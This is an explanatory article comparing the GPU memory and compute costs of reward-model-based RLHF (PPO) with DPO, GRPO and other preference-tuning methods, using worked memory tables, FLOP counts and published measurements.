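# Compute and memory costs of reward-model-based RLHF and reward-model-free preference tuning

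## What does each pipeline train, and which models does it keep running?

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers collect comparisons between responses and use them to make the model's answers more helpful, safer or better in style. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. In standard RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write higher-scoring responses. Since 2023, many developers have used a shorter process, direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no reward model in the training loop.

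Both pipelines can start from the same data, and in theory they pursue the same objective. Most of the difference in their compute and memory use comes from how many models must be in GPU memory at once and whether the language model must generate new text during training.

### The shared starting point

After pretraining, a language model mainly continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with loosely related facts, while Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered in two sentences. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step towards the tuned model's behaviour. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

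The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). A person or another AI model can choose which response is preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36. The labels are noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

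### Reward-model-based RLHF, step by step

To build a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer, which gives probabilities over the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. They then fit that number to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

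$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference into a probability. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The training loss is the negative log of that probability, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

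The reward model can be smaller than the policy, which is the language model being trained. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved a lot of compute and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy $\pi_\theta$ that scores well without drifting far from where it started:

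$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Text consists of discrete tokens, so no gradient passes from the score back through a sampled response. The pipeline therefore needs reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). One round of PPO goes as follows.

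1. **Generate.** The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, one token at a time. These responses are the rollouts. The prompts need no human labels.

2. **Score.** The reward model reads each finished rollout and outputs one number $s$. This takes a single forward pass over the text, with no token-by-token writing, and the reward model stays frozen.

3. **Compute the KL penalty.** The reference model, also frozen, reads the same rollouts and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The reward at token $t$ of a response of length $T$ is then
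$$r_t = s\cdot\mathbf{1}[t=T] - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}$$
so every token carries a small penalty or bonus, and the last token carries the score as well.

4. **Estimate advantages.** The critic predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t$ is roughly the reward that did come minus that prediction. In Lambert's illustration a response ends up worth 0.73 while the critic's prediction at an early token is 0.45, so that token gets an advantage of 0.28. Production systems mostly use a smoother version, generalized advantage estimation, which combines prediction errors over several steps.

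5. **Update.** PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. With $\rho_t$ as the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it, PPO maximizes $\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)$, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further than $\varepsilon$ in one round. A separate squared-error loss pulls the critic's predictions towards the rewards observed.

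The next round starts with fresh rollouts from the updated policy.

PPO trains two models, the policy and the critic, and keeps two frozen, the reward model and the reference model. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a common setup in which the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse. The reward model scores a whole response, and freezing it gives the policy a fixed target. The critic predicts from a partial response what reward the current policy will receive. That prediction becomes outdated whenever the policy changes, so training has to update the critic every round.

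### DPO, and why the reward model drops out

DPO uses one loss on the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $h_\theta$ is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that a model assigns to a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A training step needs four such probabilities per pair, because both responses are evaluated under both the policy and the reference model. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response's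 log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The loss has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry loss, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ where the reward used to be. The substitution comes from the KL-penalized objective. For any reward function $r$, that objective has a known exact solution:

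$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses. The formula is of little direct use, since the normalizing term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

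$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, cancels. Substituting this difference into $\mathcal{L}_R$ and replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the DPO loss. This loss has no separate KL term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the reference model inside it already imposes the KL constraint.

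The derivation shows that the two objectives are equivalent, assuming preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO and PPO runs on the same finite set of pairs may still produce models of different quality, because PPO keeps scoring new responses from the current policy, while DPO uses only the responses already in the dataset.

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model still has to generate pairs of responses, which people label before tuning starts. In practice, developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset. If the model that generated the public responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference.

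### Four components that need not go together

Moving from PPO to DPO removes the reward model, the critic and generation during training, but keeps the reference model. Descriptions of DPO often present it as RLHF without the reward model, which leaves out the other two changes. Other methods remove different combinations of these components.

Critic-free RL removes the critic and keeps the rest of the loop. Its best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt from the policy. To compute a response's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and ReMax compares it with the reward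 for a response generated by taking the most likely token at each step. DeepSeek gave two reasons for dropping the critic: it adds memory and computation because it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to make accurate token-level predictions when only the last token gets a score. GRPO still needs the reference model because it keeps the KL penalty, moving it from the reward into the loss.

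Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a math answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code. It works with PPO or with critic-free methods. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss, but the policy generates new pairs of responses during training, and a reward model or an AI judge picks the better response in each pair. Reference-free losses such as ORPO and SimPO train on fixed pairs without a second model.

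| Method | Reward model | Critic | Reference model | Generation during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic-free RL with a reward model (GRPO, RLOO, ReMax) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| RL with verifiable rewards | No, an automatic check | Only with PPO | If the KL penalty stays | Yes |
| DPO | No | No | Yes | No |
| Online DPO | Yes, or an AI judge | No | Yes | Yes |
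| Reference-free losses (ORPO, SimPO) | No | No | No | No |

Removing the reward model and removing generation are separate savings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no reward model, but the policy still generates every rollout token by token. DPO removes the critic and generation along with the reward model, so a measured gap between PPO and DPO is a poor estimate of the compute and memory the reward model uses.

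In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference in resource use between PPO and GRPO entirely to the critic, and the difference between GRPO and DPO partly to generation. The first claim holds only if PPO and GRPO generate the same number of responses. Lambert notes that GRPO users often sample far more responses per prompt than PPO users do, and DeepSeek sampled 64 per question, so generation can use up some of the resources saved by removing the critic.

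### The units of cost

Trained models cost much more memory than frozen ones of the same size. A frozen model needs its weights and some working space. A trained model also needs gradients, optimizer state and stored activations. The later comparisons use these terms:

- **Weights** (or parameters) are the numbers that make up a model, seven billion of them in a "7B" model.
- **Gradients** are the values, one for each trained weight, that tell the optimizer which way and how strongly to change that weight.
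- **Optimizer state** is the set of running averages and full-precision weights that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps for every trained parameter.
- **Activation memory** holds the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them to compute gradients.
- The **KV cache** stores attention keys and values for the text so far, so that a model can generate the next token without reprocessing everything before it.
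- A **FLOP** is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, so a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two.
- A **GPU-hour** is one GPU in use for one hour.

Lambert reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took four weeks on 200 GPUs, which is about 134,000 GPU-hours. For DeepSeek-R1, he cites 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on Nvidia H800 chips, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Both figures are for large reasoning runs and far exceed what an ordinary preference-tuning run needs. GPU-hours also depend on the chip, so totals are comparable only when the hardware is similar.

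## How much GPU memory does each pipeline need?

A training run fails if it needs more memory than its GPUs have, so memory determines the smallest machine that can run each method. Much of the estimate comes from multiplying each model's parameter count by the bytes needed per parameter. The rest depends on response length, how many responses the GPUs process at once, and which steps of the training loop hold memory at the same time.

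### Bytes per parameter

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, derived the figure behind most later estimates. In mixed-precision training, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) because GPUs process them faster. The optimizer works in 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each), since many updates are so small that a 16-bit weight would round them away. With the Adam optimizer, each trained parameter needs:

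- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight;
- 2 bytes for its 16-bit gradient;
- 12 bytes of optimizer state, made up of a 32-bit copy of the weight, a running average of its gradient and a running average of its squared gradient, at 4 bytes each.

Training takes 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, so a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB before it processes any text, although its 16-bit weights take up only 3 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, from January 2026, still uses the same convention. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes per parameter for its weights. Each billion parameters therefore needs roughly 16 GB in a model being trained and 2 GB in a frozen one.

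Some sources count 18 bytes per trained parameter, which is the total with a 32-bit gradient (2 + 4 + 12). Many developers keep the gradient in 32 bits because rounding errors build up when they sum the gradients of several small batches.

Other setups reach 16 bytes by a different route. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes 32-bit weights, 32-bit gradients and two 32-bit Adam averages, which is 4 + 4 + 8. For a model with about 4.7 billion parameters this comes to 69.4 GiB, eight times the 8.7 GiB of its 16-bit weights. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.)

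Developers can also halve the memory by lowering precision alone. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) reports 30.5 GiB of optimizer state for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, which has 8.19 billion parameters. That is 4 bytes per parameter, enough to store both Adam averages in 16 bits but not a 32-bit copy of the weights as well. The whole run peaked at 63.6 GiB, while the 16-byte rule gives 122 GiB before activations. The risk is less stable training, which is the reason *Placement Semantics* gives for keeping the 32-bit copy.

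### The count for an 8B model

Suppose the policy, critic, reward model and reference model each have 8 billion parameters, and that each trained parameter needs 16 bytes of memory and each frozen parameter needs 2 bytes.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | Total at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free loss | Policy | None | 16 | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 18 | 144 GB |
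| Critic-free RL with verifiable rewards | Policy | Reference | 18 | 144 GB |
| Critic-free RL with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 20 | 160 GB |
| PPO with verifiable rewards | Policy, critic | Reference | 34 | 272 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 36 | 288 GB |

On GPUs with 80 GB each, DPO needs at least two and PPO at least four, before counting anything that depends on the text.

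PPO needs 144 GB more than DPO, 128 GB for the critic and 16 GB for the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, puts the saving from GRPO at "close to half the run's memory", which is roughly consistent with the critic's 44% share of PPO's total.

PPO's total is exactly twice DPO's, whatever the precision, because PPO has two trained models and two frozen ones, while DPO has one of each. At 18 bytes per trained parameter, the totals are 40 bytes for PPO and 20 for DPO, and at 8 bytes they are 20 and 10. By this count, PPO needs 2.25 times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning, but Santacroce and colleagues put the figure at more than three times.

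Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) find the same factor of two in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. They count 18 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one, which gives 140 GB for DPO and 280 GB for PPO with 7B models. They present these as lower bounds that exclude activations, the KV cache and temporary buffers.

The survey's table gives GRPO the same 140 GB as DPO because it counts only a policy and a reference model. That is right for verifiable rewards, but a 7B reward model would add 14 GB, for a total of 154 GB. The table also lists ORPO with DPO as a method that keeps a reference model, but ORPO is reference-free, as Besta and colleagues note. The survey's comment on that row does mention that reference-free variants need less memory. Under the survey's assumptions, ORPO needs 126 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning.

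### When the models differ in size

Nothing requires the four models to be equally large. Let $P$, $C$ and $R$ be the sizes of the policy, critic and reward model in billions of parameters. The reference model is as large as the policy, so the memory for PPO in GB is

$$M_{\mathrm{PPO}} = 16(P + C) + 2(P + R)$$

while DPO needs $18P$.

With a 70B policy, an 8B critic and an 8B reward model, PPO needs 1,404 GB: 1,120 GB for the policy, 140 GB for the reference model, 128 GB for the critic and 16 GB for the reward model. DPO on the same policy needs 1,260 GB. PPO needs only 11% more, so a developer with enough memory for the DPO run has almost enough for the PPO run. InstructGPT is a real example of a pipeline whose reward model is much smaller than its policy.

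In the reverse case, a developer might train an 8B policy against a 70B reward model, hoping for more accurate scores. Critic-free RL then needs 284 GB and DPO needs 144 GB. The 140 GB difference is the reward model's weights. PPO with an 8B critic needs 412 GB. If the critic instead starts as a copy of the reward model, PPO needs 1,404 GB, nearly ten times as much as DPO, because all 70 billion of the critic's parameters need gradients and optimizer state.

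PPO can need about 1.1 to 10 times as much memory as DPO, depending on model sizes alone. It needs twice as much when every model is the same size.

### Activations, logits and the KV cache

The memory needed to store the parameters doesn't depend on response length, but three other uses of memory grow with the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gives a sense of their scale. It has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 (the number of values that represent each token inside a layer) and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Suppose a preference pair consists of two sequences of 2,048 tokens each, including the prompts, for a total of 4,096 tokens.

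**Activations** can take more memory than the model itself. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that the 1.5B GPT-2 model needs about 60 GB of activation memory for a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, two and a half times the 24 GB needed for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. The model has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so this is about 24 bytes per token per layer per unit of width. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 3.1 MB per token, or 13 GB for the pair. The true figure is probably higher, because Llama's gated feed-forward layers have two parallel projections where GPT-2's have one, and so produce more intermediate results to store.

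Most developers avoid much of this with activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing. The GPU keeps only the input to each layer and recalculates everything else during the backward pass. Those inputs take 0.26 MB per token, so the pair needs about 1.1 GB, plus working space for the layer under recalculation. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that recalculation increases computation by about 33%.

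DPO has a memory disadvantage because both responses in a pair must go through the policy before the loss can be computed. The usual implementation joins them into one batch, which in effect doubles the batch size, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). When the Tulu 3 team trained a 70B model with DPO, they instead ran the preferred and rejected responses through the model separately. Separate forward passes solve only part of the problem. *TeleBoost* (2026), which applies DPO to video generation, attributes high peak memory to the backward pass, where a single call keeps the intermediate results of both responses until it finishes. It proposes running a separate backward pass for each response. This is mathematically valid because the two responses affect each other's gradients only through one number, the weight that the loss gives to the pair.

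PPO can process a single rollout at a time, so its smallest possible batch has half as many tokens as DPO's. PPO also has to store activations for the critic, but not at the same time as the policy's activations if the two models are updated one after the other.

**Logits** are the scores that the model gives to every token in the vocabulary at every position, before it turns them into probabilities. In 32-bit numbers, one position takes 128,256 × 4 bytes, or about 0.5 MB. The pair needs 2.1 GB, twice as much as its activations after recomputation, and the loss calculation may briefly hold a second or third copy. A single reasoning rollout of 16,384 tokens needs 8.4 GB. The reference model also produces logits, but since it does not train, the software can keep only the probabilities of the tokens that occur. The critic and the reward model do not score the vocabulary, so they add almost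 nothing to this memory.

**The KV cache** exists only while a model generates text, so DPO training has none. Besta and colleagues give the number of stored values for one rollout as $2(S+T)Ld$, where the 2 counts one key and one value, $S$ and $T$ are the lengths of the prompt and the response, $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. That formula would give 0.52 MB per token for an 8B model with 16-bit values. Llama 3.1 8B needs a quarter of that, 0.13 MB, because groups of attention heads share their keys and values.

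With 64 rollouts of 2,048 tokens in progress at once, the cache takes 17 GB. At 16,384 tokens each, a plausible length for reasoning tasks, it takes 137 GB, which is more than the 128 GB that critic-free RL can save by dropping the critic. Developers can limit the cache's size by generating fewer responses at once, but generation then takes longer.

Some memory goes to overhead that no formula predicts well. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts fragmentation, meaning free memory in pieces too small to use, at 5% to 30% of allocated memory. Buffers for communication between GPUs add 0.8 to 2 GB per device.

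### Which phases share the memory

Adding up every item overstates the memory a well-organized run needs, because no phase of a PPO round uses everything. With four 8B models, generation needs the policy's 16 GB of weights and the KV cache. Scoring needs the weights of the reference model, reward model and critic, which total 48 GB, plus a little working space. Updating the policy needs 128 GB plus activations, and updating the critic needs the same.

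If everything stays on the GPUs, the 288 GB is always occupied, and the 64 long rollouts raise the peak during generation to about 425 GB. Developers can reduce this with CPU offloading, which moves each model to main memory whenever the current phase does not need it. If the policy and critic also update one after the other, the peak falls to 128 GB plus activations. That is less than the 144 GB for a DPO run that keeps its reference model on the GPUs, although DPO can also get down to 128 GB if developers compute the reference probabilities in advance.

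Offloading uses main memory and transfer time to save GPU memory. In this example, main memory has to hold at least 160 GB while the policy updates, and data has to move back and forth in every round. Rajbhandari and colleagues noted that transfers could take up to half of training time in earlier offloading systems. *RL in the Wild* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reports that developers commonly offload the optimizer state first, then weights and gradients if memory is still short. It found that such coarse policies use GPU memory poorly and slow training down. They still make small machines usable. *DART-ES* (2026) includes GRPO runs on four GPUs with 32 GiB each, with the policy's weights, the optimizer state, the reference model and the activations all offloaded.

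Memory still in use after one phase can raise the peak of the next. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) measured memory separately for generation and for the policy update, using Qwen3-8B and 64 rollouts of 16,384 tokens. The paper's method had a higher peak during generation than the methods it was compared with. Generation added about the same amount of memory for each method, but the paper's method already had more in use when generation began.

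Sharding spreads a model over several GPUs. In plain data-parallel training, each GPU processes different examples but holds a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, which wastes memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed this duplication in three stages, which *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) summarizes. ZeRO-1 divides the optimizer state among the GPUs, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 divides the weights as well. The table applies each stage to 8B models on eight GPUs, with frozen models divided only in the last row.

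| What the GPUs share out | DPO, per GPU | PPO with a reward model, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Optimizer state (ZeRO-1) | 60 GB | 120 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients (ZeRO-2) | 46 GB | 92 GB |
| Everything, including frozen weights (ZeRO-3) | 18 GB | 36 GB |

On eight 80 GB GPUs, DPO fits with ZeRO-1 or any higher stage. PPO fits only with ZeRO-3, which splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer states across the GPUs, or with some of this data moved to main memory. ZeRO-3 increases communication between GPUs by about 50%, so PPO's greater memory needs can also slow training.

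These stages don't reduce the memory used by activations and logits, because each GPU still processes its own examples. With full sharding across 64 GPUs, DPO's share falls to 2.25 GB per GPU and PPO's to 4.5 GB. PPO's share is still twice as large, but the difference is only about 2 GB on an 80 GB card, and response length and batch size affect memory use far more. PPO's larger parameter memory is mainly a problem for people with few GPUs.

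### Measured peaks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report measured peak memory for both full-parameter DPO and full-parameter PPO on the same model and hardware. The available measurements come from separate experiments, so they are useful for checking the count but are poor evidence of how much the two methods differ in memory use.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports memory use for PPO with a 4B policy and a 4B critic, trained with verifiable rewards on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. By the count, the two trained models need 128 GB, or 16 GB per GPU with full sharding. Measured allocated memory peaked at 22.0 GB per GPU, which leaves about 6 GB for everything else. Reserved memory, which includes space the software has claimed but is not using, peaked at 32.4 GB.

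For DPO, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports a run with an 8.03-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with weights, gradients and Adam averages all in 32 bits. Six GPUs had 16.25 GiB allocated and two had 11.09 GiB, for a total of 119.7 GiB. This nearly equals the 119.6 GiB calculated for the policy alone, but the reference model would need another 29.9 GiB in the same precision. The reading may have been taken after the software freed the gradients, which take up as much memory as the reference model. If so, peak memory use was higher than the reading.

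Another DPO measurement is several times larger. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports a peak of 77 GB per GPU for DPO on Llama 3 8B with eight H100s, and 69 GB for the reference-free SimPO. These figures may come from the 2024 SimPO paper, whose setup the study reuses. With full sharding, the count for DPO would be only 18 GB per GPU. The other 59 GB would have to come from activations, logits, buffers and any unsharded models. This DPO run used more than twice as much memory as the 4B PPO run, but the difference reflects batch sizes and software settings more than the methods.

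*M3PO* (2025) lists peak memory of 14 GB for DPO and 24 GB for "RLHF (Simulated)" on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, but these figures are too unclear to support a ratio. Storing 7 billion 16-bit weights alone takes 14 GB, so that cannot be the total for full-parameter training. The same table lists 16 GB for supervised fine-tuning, more than for DPO, although DPO normally adds a reference model. The numbers may reflect adapters, sharding or rough estimates.

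*ESSAM* (2026) reports memory use for PPO but not DPO. Its figures, presumably in GB across all GPUs, are 57 for PPO on a 0.5B model and about 314 on both a 7B and an 8B model. Counting only weights, gradients and optimizer state for the pipeline with a reward model gives 18 GB at 0.5B, so most of the memory in that run went to something else. The nearly identical figures for the two larger models suggest that the software reserved a fixed share of GPU memory, as text-generation engines commonly do to make room for the KV cache. A measured peak can therefore be higher than the memory a program needs.

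Even a comparison within one study can be misleading. *OR Else* (2026) reports that PPO runs used about 5.5 to 6 GB of GPU memory during training and GRPO runs about 4 GB, but it warns against attributing the difference to the method. The GRPO runs kept most of the reward model in main memory and limited responses to 64 tokens, while the PPO runs kept the reward model on the GPU and allowed 128 tokens.

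## How much computation does each pipeline use, and where does the time go?

Once a run fits in memory, its cost depends on how long it occupies the GPUs. For responses of the same length, one PPO rollout needs about 1.4 times as many FLOPs as one DPO preference pair. PPO runs usually take much longer than expected from this ratio, mainly because the policy generates each rollout one token at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

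### Counting FLOPs per token

For a model with $P$ parameters, a forward pass needs about $2P$ FLOPs per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs about $4P$, because it computes gradients for the intermediate results as well as the weights. Training on one token therefore needs about $6P$ FLOPs. The table applies these figures to models of equal size, with one update pass over each batch.

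| Step | PPO | Critic-free RL with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | $2P$ | $2P$ | None |
| Compute the old policy's probabilities | $2P$ | $2P$ | None |
| Compute the reference probabilities | $2P$ | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Score with the reward model | $2P$ | $2P$ | None |
| Predict rewards with the critic | $2P$ | None | None |
| Update the policy | $6P$ | $6P$ | $6P$ |
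| Update the critic | $6P$ | None | None |
| **Total per response token** | **$22P$** | **$14P$** | **$8P$** |

A preference pair contains two responses, so DPO uses $16P$ FLOPs for each token position in the pair. With an 8B model and 1,000-token responses, this comes to 128 trillion FLOPs per pair, compared with 176 trillion per PPO rollout.

The reward model accounts for $2P$ of PPO's $22P$ per token, or about 9%. The critic accounts for $8P$, or about 36%, because PPO trains it as well as using it to make predictions. Replacing only the reward model with an automatic check that uses negligible compute would still leave $20P$ per token.

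Some pipelines can also skip the separate pass for the old policy's probabilities. Besta and colleagues assume that the trainer reuses the values already calculated during generation, which brings PPO down to $20P$. Many developers recompute them because generation and training software can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The mismatch can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. The two programs sometimes choose different experts, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fix in which the trainer reuses the choices recorded during generation.

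With unequal models, the PPO count becomes $12P + 8C + 2R$, where $C$ and $R$ are the sizes of the critic and the reward model. For a 70B policy with an 8B critic and an 8B reward model, the PPO rollout needs 920 billion FLOPs per token, about 18% fewer than the 1,120 billion for a DPO pair. With an 8B policy, a 70B critic, and a 70B reward model, the rollout needs about six times as many FLOPs as the pair.

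Several other choices change the ratio:

- **Activation recomputation** adds a forward pass to every update. PPO rises to $26P$ and a DPO pair to $20P$, so the ratio falls slightly, to 1.3.
- **Repeated updates** on the same rollouts add $12P$ each. With four passes over each batch, PPO needs $58P$, about 3.6 times as much as one DPO pair, and the reward model's share falls to about 3%. DPO developers may also go through their data more than once, at $12P$ per pair if they have stored the reference probabilities.
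- **Long responses** make attention more expensive. By the formula that Besta and colleagues use, attention adds $2L(S+T)d$ FLOPs per token to a forward pass, with the same symbols as in their KV cache formula. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 3% extra at 2,048 tokens and 27% at 16,384. Both pipelines pay this cost.

The count also leaves out reward model training. Training a reward model as large as the policy takes $6P$ FLOPs per token for each of the two responses, or $12P$ per position in a pair. This is three-quarters of the FLOPs that DPO needs for one pass over the same pairs, and it is used before reinforcement learning begins.

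The number of rollouts can matter far more than any of these adjustments. Critic-free RL needs $14P$ FLOPs per token for each rollout, so eight rollouts per prompt need as many FLOPs as seven DPO pairs. DeepSeek's 64 rollouts per question are equivalent to 56 pairs. Reasoning models also generate long responses, and FLOPs grow at least in proportion to response length. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports an average of more than 10,000 tokens per rollout for the Allen Institute's reasoning models.

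### Why generation is slow

Generating a response takes about as many FLOPs as scoring it, but much more time. When the text already exists, as it does for the reward model and throughout DPO training, a model can process all the tokens in parallel. The GPU reads each weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. During generation, the model can't start on a token until it has the previous one, so the GPU rereads all the weights for every new token.

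An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. When an 8B model generates a single response, reading its 16 GB of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds. Generating 2,048 tokens therefore takes at least about 10 seconds. At the GPU's peak speed, an 8B reward model could score the same response in about 0.03 seconds.

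Generating many responses at once reduces the waste, because the GPU reads the weights once per step for all of them. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) says that memory bandwidth typically limits this stage and that large batches help. But each response has its own KV cache, which the GPU must also read for every new token. With 64 responses of 2,048 tokens each, the caches add 17 GB to the 16 GB of weights. Each step then takes about 10 milliseconds, although the arithmetic takes only about one.

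*REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) timed each part of a PPO step on 16 H100s, using a 7B policy, critic, reward model and reference model. The batch had 512 prompts, and each prompt and its response totaled 2,048 tokens. The step took 122.6 seconds when every model was spread across all the GPUs in the same way. The pipeline has no separate pass for the old policy's probabilities, so the FLOP shares below are out of $20P$.

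| Step | Share of FLOPs | Time | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 44.2 s | 36% |
| Reward model | 10% | 7.3 s | 6% |
| Reference model | 10% | 7.6 s | 6% |
| Critic predictions | 10% | 6.8 s | 6% |
| Critic update | 30% | 24.3 s | 20% |
| Policy update | 30% | 24.7 s | 20% |

Generation took six times as long as reward scoring for about the same number of FLOPs, but it still took only a little over a third of the step time. The test favoured generation because the responses were short and Mei and colleagues made them all equally long.

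In real runs, a few long responses can hold up a whole batch. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, reports that when generation and training take turns, most GPUs sit idle until the slowest rollout finishes, and the trainer also waits because it needs the complete batch. This waiting takes up a large part of each batch's time in tasks with long texts or tool use. *ReFlow* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that generation can take around 80% of total training time.

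For its 32B reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team used eight H100 nodes for training and 20 for generation, but the training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. In one run that the team considered broadly representative, a step lasted 1,000 seconds, of which 125 went to training. Generation would have had to be more than eight times faster for training to become the bottleneck.

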